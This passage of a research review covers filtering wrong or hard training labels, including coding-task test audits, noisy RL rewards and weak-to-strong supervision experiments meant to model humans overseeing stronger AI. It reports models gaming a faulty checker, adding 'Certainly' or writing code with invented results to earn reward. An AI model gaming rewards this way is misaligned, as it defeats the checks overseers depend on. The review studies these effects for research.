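Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 images, and 774 of them depended strongly on a single training image. The experiment overstates the loss an ordinary filter would cause, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on this test set. Some pairs were also near-duplicates or photographs from the same session.

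Later work has extended and qualified the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that in language tasks, removing the most memorised items again did more damage than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features, as well as with near-identical cases. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that many memorised items don't noticeably affect any test item. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising errors can harm a model when many labels are wrong. Feldman and Zhang also describe memorisation as suited to data that are "mostly noiseless". The argument for keeping suspect items is therefore weakest for datasets with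 many label errors.

### When difficult preference pairs do harm

Training on some correctly labelled items may make a model worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained models on half of the pairs, measured the loss on the other half, and called pairs with high loss difficult. They then trained four language models of seven to nine billion parameters on two datasets. In every case, training on the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs gave better results than training on the whole dataset. Adding the difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%.

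If the difficult pairs were mostly mislabelled, this result would only show filtering working as intended. Gao and colleagues argue that they weren't, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong, so the test rules out little more than the possibility that most of them were wrong. They also ran the test on the cleaner of the two datasets, but the difficult pairs did more harm in the other, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs.

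Their comparison of model sizes supports the idea that difficulty plays some part. A model with three billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and one with 14 billion did best when trained on the easiest 81%. Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously produce this difference. A dataset filtered for the smaller model would also lack about a fifth of the pairs that the larger one could use.

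These results don't necessarily contradict Feldman's theory. Gao and colleagues showed the model each pair only once, which gave it little chance to memorise them. They also measured average quality on 805 requests, as scored by a reward model. If the model got worse at a few unusual requests, or no longer followed a minority preference, the average would hardly change.

### What happened when researchers audited the tests

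The most direct test of deleting never-solved items comes from programming. SWE-Gym contains about 2,400 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model reads a problem report, changes the code, and gets a reward if the code passes hidden tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited these tests and then trained models on different selections of tasks.

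Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each check that a fix had to pass. When either suspected that a check would reject a correct fix, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed from the official fix on the suspect detail. They then ran the tests on it, and a check counted as faulty only if it rejected such a fix. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a faulty check. One task, for example, asks for a warning without specifying its wording, but the check accepts only the official wording.

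Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but the models still had to judge whether that fix was a reasonable reading of the report. Two researchers therefore checked 45 of the suspect details without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on all eight details from tasks that no model ever solved, but on only 25 of the 37 from tasks that a model sometimes solved, so the models may have overstated the errors in the second group.

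Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by giving Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, eight attempts at each task. They then trained the model three times on a sample of 512 tasks with their original tests. The last column counts groups of eight attempts with mixed results, since only those can change the model.

| Result of the first eight attempts | Tasks | Tasks with faulty tests | Mixed groups on faulty tasks |
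|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never solved | 77 | 57 (74%) | 21 |
| Sometimes solved | 435 | 85 (20%) | 461 |
| Total | 512 | 142 (28%) | 482 |

A filter that drops never-solved tasks has 74% precision and 40% recall on this sample. Human annotators from another project had labelled a larger pool of the same tasks. They marked 61% of the never-solved tasks and 21% of the others as having similar faults, so the higher fault rate among never-solved tasks doesn't depend on the two auditing models. More attempts would make the filter somewhat more precise. In the larger pool, 71% of never-solved tasks had faulty tests, compared with 79% of those that stayed unsolved after 16 further attempts with a larger budget.

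Despite this precision, the filter removes few of the errors that affect training. On the 57 faulty tasks it catches, all eight attempts nearly always scored zero. Dropping these tasks removes 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups from faulty tasks. The other 85 faulty tasks supplied 461 of the 2,365 mixed groups in the three runs, almost a fifth. In one group on the warning task, every attempt added the warning. Two attempts reproduced the official sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training then made the official sentence more likely, although nobody had asked for that wording.

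In training on audited tasks, attempts at never-solved tasks with sound tests earned a reward 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the never-solved tasks with faulty tests in the original sample. The models that audited the tests hadn't seen any pass rates, so this difference is good evidence for their verdicts. It also shows that a task can go unsolved in eight attempts and still be solved later.

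Zhang and colleagues then compared three training sets of 512 tasks. The first was the original sample. For the second, they replaced its 77 never-solved tasks with others that the model sometimes solved. The third contained only tasks that had passed the audit, with the same number of never-solved tasks as the original and nearly the same average pass rate. They trained three models on each set and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

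| Training data | Verified | Pro | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 points |
| Never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 points |

With the filter, 70.8% of groups were mixed, compared with 61.6% without it, but this produced no detectable improvement or harm. One poor run lowered the filter's average gain, which would otherwise have been 2.3 points. The advantage of auditing is more reliable, since every model trained on audited tasks gained more on average than any model trained on the original ones.

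That advantage has two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. The audited set no longer rewards attempts for matching details that the report never mentioned. Its never-solved tasks are also more useful, supplying 6.9% of its mixed groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered one. Only the second reason would mean that deleting hard tasks with sound tests harms training. A run on the audited set with its never-solved tasks replaced would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Their results also come from a single base model and a fairly short training run.

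The auditors also tried to repair tasks instead of deleting them. Where a report had left out a requirement, they tried to add it without revealing the solution, which worked for 184 of 588 tasks. On the repaired tasks they retested, the model passed about two more of its eight attempts on average, and one task went from no passes to seven after a single sentence was added. Only 42 of the 512 audited training tasks were repairs, so the training results don't show whether repairing tasks is better than removing them. The whole audit cost at least $1.30 per task.

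Removing never-solved tasks also doesn't fix tests that are too lax. Even on the audited tasks, about a quarter of the passing solutions broke something the tests didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these solutions, but the trained models' benchmark scores didn't detectably change.

### Wrong answers that a model can match

In maths, too, a wrong answer key does more damage when the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this on 800 problems with two kinds of wrong key, either a string the model was unlikely ever to produce or a wrong answer it had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8.

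| Share of wrong keys | Keys the model doesn't match | Keys the model matches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the answer keys were wrong, training on wrong keys that the model could match left it worse than before. Training on wrong keys that it could not match still improved it substantially, although only 80 problems had the right answer. The difference between the two kinds of key was much smaller when 30% to 70% were wrong, and some of the variation probably comes from chance.

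Yang and colleagues also tried training only on the items with the lowest loss, a common remedy in image classification. When half the answer keys were wrong and matchable, this cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1, which was worse than choosing items at random. In this kind of training, a low loss often means all the attempts passed or all failed, so the method keeps the problems the model learns least from.

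Their own method replaces a key with the model's most common answer once that answer has become more frequent and has stayed the same over several rounds of training. It worked better, raising the score from 35.5 to 41.9 with matchable wrong keys and from 36.1 to 44.9 with unmatched ones. But their proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key, and they exclude problems that the model has no chance of solving. The first assumption fails for a counterintuitive item with a correct key, because the model's most common answer is wrong, and the method could replace the correct key with it.

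Earlier studies had reported that models improve nearly as much when every answer in the training data is wrong as they do with correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one of these datasets, made from a model's own wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the marking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

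After removing those items, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answers that really were wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when it trained on correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the right format. But its rewards during training were about two and a half times as high as with correct labels, because it already tended to give these wrong answers. A filter creates this kind of label when it mistakenly relabels an item with the models' shared answer. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points.

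Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by people. They checked 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected questions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. Because they corrected the items instead of deleting them, the comparison shows how much better labels help, but not how much of that gain a filter could have achieved.

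### Random errors cancel out and shared errors add up

The overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm wrong rewards will do. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = share of correct attempts rewarded − share of wrong attempts rewarded

If a checker rewards 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. The paper's theory predicts that when J is positive, random errors slow training down without changing where it ends up, and that when J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, the direction of training also changed when J crossed zero.

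An item with a wrong key has a negative J whenever the model sometimes matches the key, because only wrong attempts can then earn a reward. Training on that item alone would therefore teach the wrong answer. But in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that at ordinary batch sizes, an item's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that item. The rest comes from other items, so the harm done by wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. The combined push from 100 equally strong errors is about ten times that of a single error if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times if their directions are the same.

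Wilson and colleagues tested this with attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base at 636 maths problems. They reversed some of the rewards, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest wrong attempts as correct. They estimated the cosine between the update from these altered rewards and the update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

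| Rewards reversed (approximate share) | At random | By a shared rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a random share ε of the rewards is reversed, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. When ε is 0.3, the expected update is 40% of its original size and still points in the same direction.

These reversals affected individual attempts, whereas a wrong key affects every attempt that matches either the key or the right answer. Their test of majority voting, which uses the model's most common answer to each problem as the key, is a closer comparison. The wrong keys it produced had little in common across problems, and on all five models tested the expected update pointed in the same direction as with correct keys. Still, after 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 84.5% of the MATH-500 problems for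 a model trained with correct keys and 77.2% for one trained by majority vote. Before training, the figure was 74.7%. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where models share a misconception across many problems, but they didn't test such a case.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how much damage a shared error can do. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with planted faults. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as did a rule that rejected correct answers in one format, which the model learned to avoid. Rules that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker rewarded any response containing "Certainly", the model started to include the word and its accuracy stopped improving early. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its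 accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur.

### Learning from problems the model never solves

If developers keep problems that a model never solves, they need a way for the model to learn from them. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, a model with no chance of answering a problem correctly will keep scoring zero however long it trains on that problem alone. In practice, a model can improve on other problems first. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the scores can't show which problems are close to becoming solvable.

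One approach is to give the model part of the answer. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) puts the beginning of a written solution in the prompt. On hard maths problems, the average reward rose from 0.09 with no help to 0.79 with the longest prefix. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes a hint after reading the question, a failed attempt and the reference solution. It is rewarded more for hints that seem likely to improve the first model's unaided work. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives hints only during training, and leaves the scoring unchanged. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead reformulates the problem. Up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training this way, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

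In *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026), two models each made 32 attempts at every one of about 14,000 maths problems. The model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved 46.6% of them, and the one with eight billion never solved 25.8%. For each never-solved problem, the method takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts its numerical representation to make the recorded answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then continues from there, and the method keeps the result only if it reaches the recorded answer. With the smaller model, this produced at least one successful attempt for about 40% of the never-solved problems.

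They then trained the smaller model only on the problems it had never solved. The next table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts, both averaged over four maths benchmarks.

| Training on never-solved problems | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary, 8 attempts per problem | 14.7% | 44.8% |
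| Ordinary, 16 attempts per problem | 17.7% | 50.7% |
| With revised attempts | 18.1% | 53.5% |

For this model, doubling the number of attempts achieved much of the improvement, but it took longer than the revision method. For the larger model, doubling the attempts lowered the 32-attempt score from 64.4% to 58.9%, while revision raised it slightly, to 65.1%. When Guo and colleagues trained the larger model on the full dataset instead, the 32-attempt score was 64.0% with ordinary training and 71.3% with revision. Revision uses the never-solved problems, so a developer who had deleted them could not have used this method.

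These methods make it more important to check the answer key. A method that pulls the model towards the recorded answer can make it match a wrong key it would never otherwise have matched, and then reward the mistake. If never-solved maths problems had wrong keys as often as SWE-Gym's had faulty tests, much of this extra training could reinforce wrong answers. A successful revision doesn't prove that the key is right, because the key guided the attempt.

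### Which deletions cost the most

The effect of deleting an item depends partly on how the model trains. In ordinary supervised training, every label affects the model, so a wrong label can do harm even if the model would never have produced it. Deleting errors therefore helps more in supervised training, but deleting a correct rare example also does more harm. In reinforcement learning with sampled attempts, leaving never-solved items out of a short training run does little harm. In Zhang and colleagues' original sample, the never-solved tasks made up 15% of the data but produced only 2.6% of the mixed groups.

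That is a better reason to set never-solved items aside for a while than to delete them permanently, because the sound ones become more useful as the model improves, or when a developer switches to a larger model or can supply hints. Checking their labels before deleting them matters more than the SWE-Gym filter's 74% precision might suggest, because the remaining quarter of flagged items includes those most worth keeping.

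Deleting rare items lowers accuracy on the few cases that resemble them. If 1% of future cases depend on the deleted examples and accuracy on those cases drops by 27 points, as it did on the affected images in CIFAR-100, overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 points. Random variation between training runs can easily hide a change that small, so a developer has to test the rare cases separately to detect the loss. Difficult preference pairs may be better candidates for deletion, at least for small models, but an average score can still hide a loss for people with unusual requests or minority views.

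The effect of removing counterintuitive items is harder to judge, because none of these studies trained a model with and without a verified set of them. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that if many such items correct the same bad habit, they push the model in a common direction, so losing a few at random should do little harm. But a consensus filter flags these items because the models have the habit, so it may remove nearly every example that would have corrected it. Relabelling them would probably be worse than deleting them, since each new label would reinforce the habit, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling.

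## Weak-to-strong experiments: filtering labels from a less capable supervisor

A consensus filter makes most sense when the models know more than whoever supplied the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up this situation on purpose. They worked at OpenAI on how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a substitute for that situation, they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system. The experiment has three steps:

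1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new items. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train the large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

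If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the large model. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4 as the student, ordinary training often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about a quarter with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size and almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, usually recovering about 10%.

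A student can be more accurate than its supervisor because it can use what it learned in earlier training, and the labels mainly show which task to apply that to. But students also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor on more items than the supervisor got right, so some of the answers they agreed on must have been wrong. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

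Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 wasn't specifically trained to imitate small models. GPT-4's training data also probably included questions similar to the test questions, with human answers, which would make its knowledge easier to draw out.

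### Letting the student back its own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, supervisor's label) + α × CE(prediction, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no, and α sets how much weight that answer gets. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes a version in which α starts at zero and rises during training, so the student relies on the supervisor at first and on itself later.

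This has the same effect as training on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.5. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which still favours "yes". With α at 0.5, the blend never favours the supervisor's answer over the student's, so a label that contradicts the student can lower its confidence on that item but can't reverse its answer. The loss therefore acts as a mild filter, and it weakens the supervisor's corrections as much as its mistakes.

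With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly lowered the results of smaller students. Later tests with smaller models found much weaker effects. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained a student with eight billion parameters on labels from a supervisor with half a billion. The extra term helped on 16 of 21 datasets, which could be due to chance. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly this size.

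### What dropping the disagreements removes

A stricter alternative is to delete every label that the student disagrees with. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor is right on 70 and the student on 80. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 questions, both are wrong on six, only the supervisor is wrong on 24, and only the student is wrong on 14. With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so the filter keeps 62 labels and deletes 38.

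Of the 38 deleted labels, 24 were wrong and 14 were correct. Deleting them raised the share of correct labels from 70% to about 90%. But every remaining label matches the student's own answer, including six that are wrong, so none can correct a mistake. Only the 14 deleted correct labels could have done that. They are the kind of complementary knowledge that Goel and colleagues use to explain weak-to-strong gains.

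The result changes if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. The middle column below uses an error correlation of 0.44, the average Kohli found between models from the same developer. In the last column, the supervisor makes every mistake the student makes, and some others.

| Labels out of 100 | Independent errors | Correlation 0.44 | Correlation 0.76 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kept: both right | 56 | 64 | 70 |
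| Kept: both wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Deleted: only the supervisor wrong | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| Deleted: only the student wrong | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of deleted labels that were wrong | 63% | 73% | 100% |
| Share of kept labels that are correct | 90% | 82% | 78% |

As the correlation rises, the filter's precision improves but the remaining data get worse. In the last column, it deletes only wrong labels, but the labels it keeps are less accurate than the student was initially. An audit of the deleted labels would make the filter look perfect. The number of disagreements also falls from 38 to ten, so an engineer might conclude that the supervisor's labels were unusually accurate.

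EleutherAI tested such a filter. It trained simple classifiers to predict the supervisor's labels from the student model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and output), then removed the 10% of labels that a classifier contradicted most strongly. Students trained on the remaining labels generally did worse than those trained on all the labels, although they did better on some datasets. Replacing the supervisor's labels with the classifier's predictions also gave poor results.

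Deleting 10% of the labels can't improve their accuracy much, even if every deleted label is wrong. If 70 of 100 labels are correct and the filter deletes ten wrong ones, only 78% of the rest are correct. These classifiers were also trained on the supervisor's labels, so they may have learned some of its mistakes.

### Judging a label from the supervisor's internal state

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) select labels with a small network that predicts whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The selection doesn't use the student's answers. The network's input is the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers in the supervisor's last layer at the end of its answer. Earlier research found that these numbers can show signs of a mistake that the wording of the answer doesn't reveal. The authors train the network on a source dataset with known answers, then use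 it to score the supervisor's labels on a target dataset. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

This kind of filter can keep labels that correct the student. In the example with independent errors, a filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, whatever the student's answer, would keep 66 labels. Of these, 63 would be correct, including about 13 where the student is wrong.

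For multiple-choice questions, the source was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the targets were five other datasets on science and everyday knowledge. The table gives average accuracy on the five targets. The first three students learned from an OLMo model that was right 43% of the time, and the others from a Qwen model that was right 53% of the time. Students trained on the same number of items under every method.

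| Student | No training | No filter | Two supervisors agree | Trust filter | Correct labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
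| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

With the trust filter, students achieved 93% to 114% of the improvement that correct labels gave them. These percentages measure improvement over the untrained student, not over the supervisor, so they aren't comparable with the gap recovered by the students in Burns et al. For five of the eight students, the difference between the trust filter and correct labels was within the noise.

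Part of this success probably comes from an overlap between the datasets. The large training collection distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network may well have been trained on the answers to the questions it was scoring. On three of the five targets, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, it separated right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996. The OLMo supervisor answers only a third of OpenBookQA's questions correctly, so its hidden state alone is unlikely to explain that result. On the other two targets, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.85, and the trust filter still beat unfiltered labels for all eight students, but by only 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

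Keeping only labels on which two weak supervisors agreed had mixed results. It helped all three OLMo students, by up to two points, and made little difference to the two smallest Qwen students. But it lowered the accuracy of the three largest Qwen students by about one point. Most of that loss came from OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. These three students lost between 2.6 and 3.4 points on ARC-Challenge but nothing on ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions. The agreement rule may have removed the harder questions from which large students had most to learn, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't test that explanation, and the OLMo students lost nothing on ARC-Challenge.

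The maths experiments used reinforcement learning to train students, with the supervisor's answers as the answer key, and tested them on AIME competition problems. Training on trust-filtered labels from a supervisor that solved only 4% of AIME problems raised an eight-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%. Unfiltered labels gave 26.0% and correct labels 27.4%, so the filter added little. Qwen models can also improve in this kind of training when the rewards are meaningless, so a second experiment with a Llama student, which is less prone to this, is more convincing. Training on unfiltered labels lowered the Llama student's score on another maths test from 45.8% to 43.0%, while the trust filter raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels.

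The chess results varied most. The largest Qwen student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels, compared with 39.9% after training on the key. The largest OLMo student solved 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with the key. Trusted labels may have worked better for the Qwen students partly because some of the key's moves are not the best available. Stockfish, a strong chess program, was available here as an independent check. When a trusted label differed from the key, Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher, which showed that many of the apparent errors were good moves. Replacing these labels with the key's moves lowered the accuracy of all four Qwen students tested, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

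Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of Qwen models in which each student labelled puzzles for the next larger one. The last model solved 48.2% of puzzles, four points more than when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor.

The method depends on having correct labels for a similar task. A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of only 0.56, little better than guessing. The method also needs a fair number of correct labels. On chess, the AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

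### Asking the supervisor only when the student doesn't know

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict when the student is right instead of when the supervisor is. They have the student answer questions from a separate dataset with known answers, then train a classifier to recognise which questions the student gets right. They keep every new question for training. If the classifier puts the chance that the student is right above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

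The next table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student and a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor on three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervisor alone | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student, all supervisor labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student, confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Student, selective labels | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
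| Student, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training did best on all three, though it beat the strongest rival method on BoolQ by only 0.06 points. It was also safer with a very weak supervisor. When the labels came from GPT-2, the student scored 62.2% on BoolQ with the confidence loss, below the supervisor's own 64.9%, and 68.6% with selective training.

The method relies on the supervisor for the questions that the student finds hard. One of Lang and colleagues' examples asks whether "acid snow" is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The classifier estimated a 13% chance that the student would judge this correctly, so the label would come from the supervisor, a smaller model that is unlikely to do better on an answer so close to the correct one. On counterintuitive questions, the method will replace a correct label with the student's error if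 the student is confidently wrong and the classifier has seen no similar mistakes.

### Supervisors whose mistakes follow a pattern

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student performed worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

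Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and first trains the student on the images they all label the same way. After this warm-up, the student trains on every image, and the method learns how much weight to give each supervisor. Disagreement therefore delays an image's use but doesn't permanently exclude it. Jeon and colleagues report that the method did better than the best alternative on image classification, text classification and preference data. In the basic version, the supervisors differ only in their random starting values, so the warm-up may include images they all mislabel in the same way.

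Supervisors can also learn misleading shortcuts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on pasture and camels in deserts. A weak model may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. In their theory, the student's advantage over its supervisor tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the share of such unusual images in the supervisor's training data and the share in the student's. Experiments on four image datasets followed this pattern. When the supervisor's training data had few unusual images, giving the student more of them reduced its advantage.

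Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on only the images it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor had seen few unusual images and the student's data contained many, the method helped partly because it removed a larger share of the unusual ones. Accuracy on the group with the highest error rate also rose on average in the three datasets where this could be measured.

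Here, the unusual images are the ones the supervisor is likely to mislabel, so deleting them removes more false information than useful information. Feldman and Zhang found that removing rare images was especially harmful, but most of their rare images were presumably labeled correctly.

Which of the supervisor's mistakes does the student inherit? Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students. Suppose a student can learn only straight lines, and two supervisors each give it four labels:

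| Item | True value | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both supervisors are off by one on every item. The best straight line through A's labels is exactly the true one, because a straight line can't reproduce A's zigzag of errors. The best line through B's labels is one too high everywhere, because a straight line can reproduce a constant error perfectly. For students of this kind, Li and Cai show that

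student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce

where both errors are average squared errors. A filter that looked for labels far from the trained student's predictions would flag all four of A's, whose errors did no harm, and none of B's.

Comparing supervisors doesn't solve this problem because, as with Afrin and Shihab's judges, it doesn't reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the unlabelled data and each supervisor's answers are the same in both, but the better choice of supervisor differs. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels, but perhaps not many, since the number depends on how many supervisors there are and not on the size of the student. These results cover only linear students, and the experiments use only simulated data. It is still unknown whether large language models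 inherit errors in the same way.

### Can easy items make up for lost hard ones?

The trust filter kept mostly easy items for training. With the smallest Qwen supervisor in the maths experiment, it kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems but only 14 of the 890 hardest, and just three of those 14 had correct labels. The student still improved on AIME problems. This could mean that easy items are enough, and that deleting hard ones matters less than earlier sections suggested.

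This argument has some merit. A supervisor that can solve almost no hard problems produces few correct labels for them, so even a perfect filter would have kept very few. And if the student already has the knowledge and only needs to be shown the task, easy items can demonstrate it well.

The chess experiment separates the effect of easy puzzles from the effect of accurate labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles at random but with the same mix of difficulty as the trust filter's selection. Compared with an ordinary random selection, this easier mix raised the two smaller students' results by 2.7 points each. It lowered the two larger students' results by 1.0 and 2.2 points, with the bigger drop for the most capable student. The trust filter still improved the larger students' results by 4.3 and 6.0 points, so the benefit of more accurate labels outweighed the loss of difficult puzzles.

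The comparison with correct labels is also less demanding than it sounds. Students given correct labels trained on only as many items as the other students, up to 2,000 per dataset for multiple-choice questions, rather than on all the items in a fully labelled dataset. In chess, untrained models scored 0% and often failed to write a valid move, so some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. Even with unfiltered labels, chess students improved by 70% to 96% as much as they did with correct labels.

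Most importantly, the labels in these experiments came from a source that was usually weaker than the student. When a consensus filter deletes an expert's answer because several models reject it, the expert may know more than the models do, and the expert's labels are most valuable where the models are wrong. Human supervisors of a very capable system would probably fall between these cases, less accurate than the system overall but right about some things it gets wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the 14 labels that the agreement filter deletes are of this kind. To measure the effect of losing them, an experimenter could train one student on trusted easy items alone and another on the same items plus verified labels that contradict the student, then test both on new questions where the verified label contradicts the student.

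## Checking labels that no expert can settle

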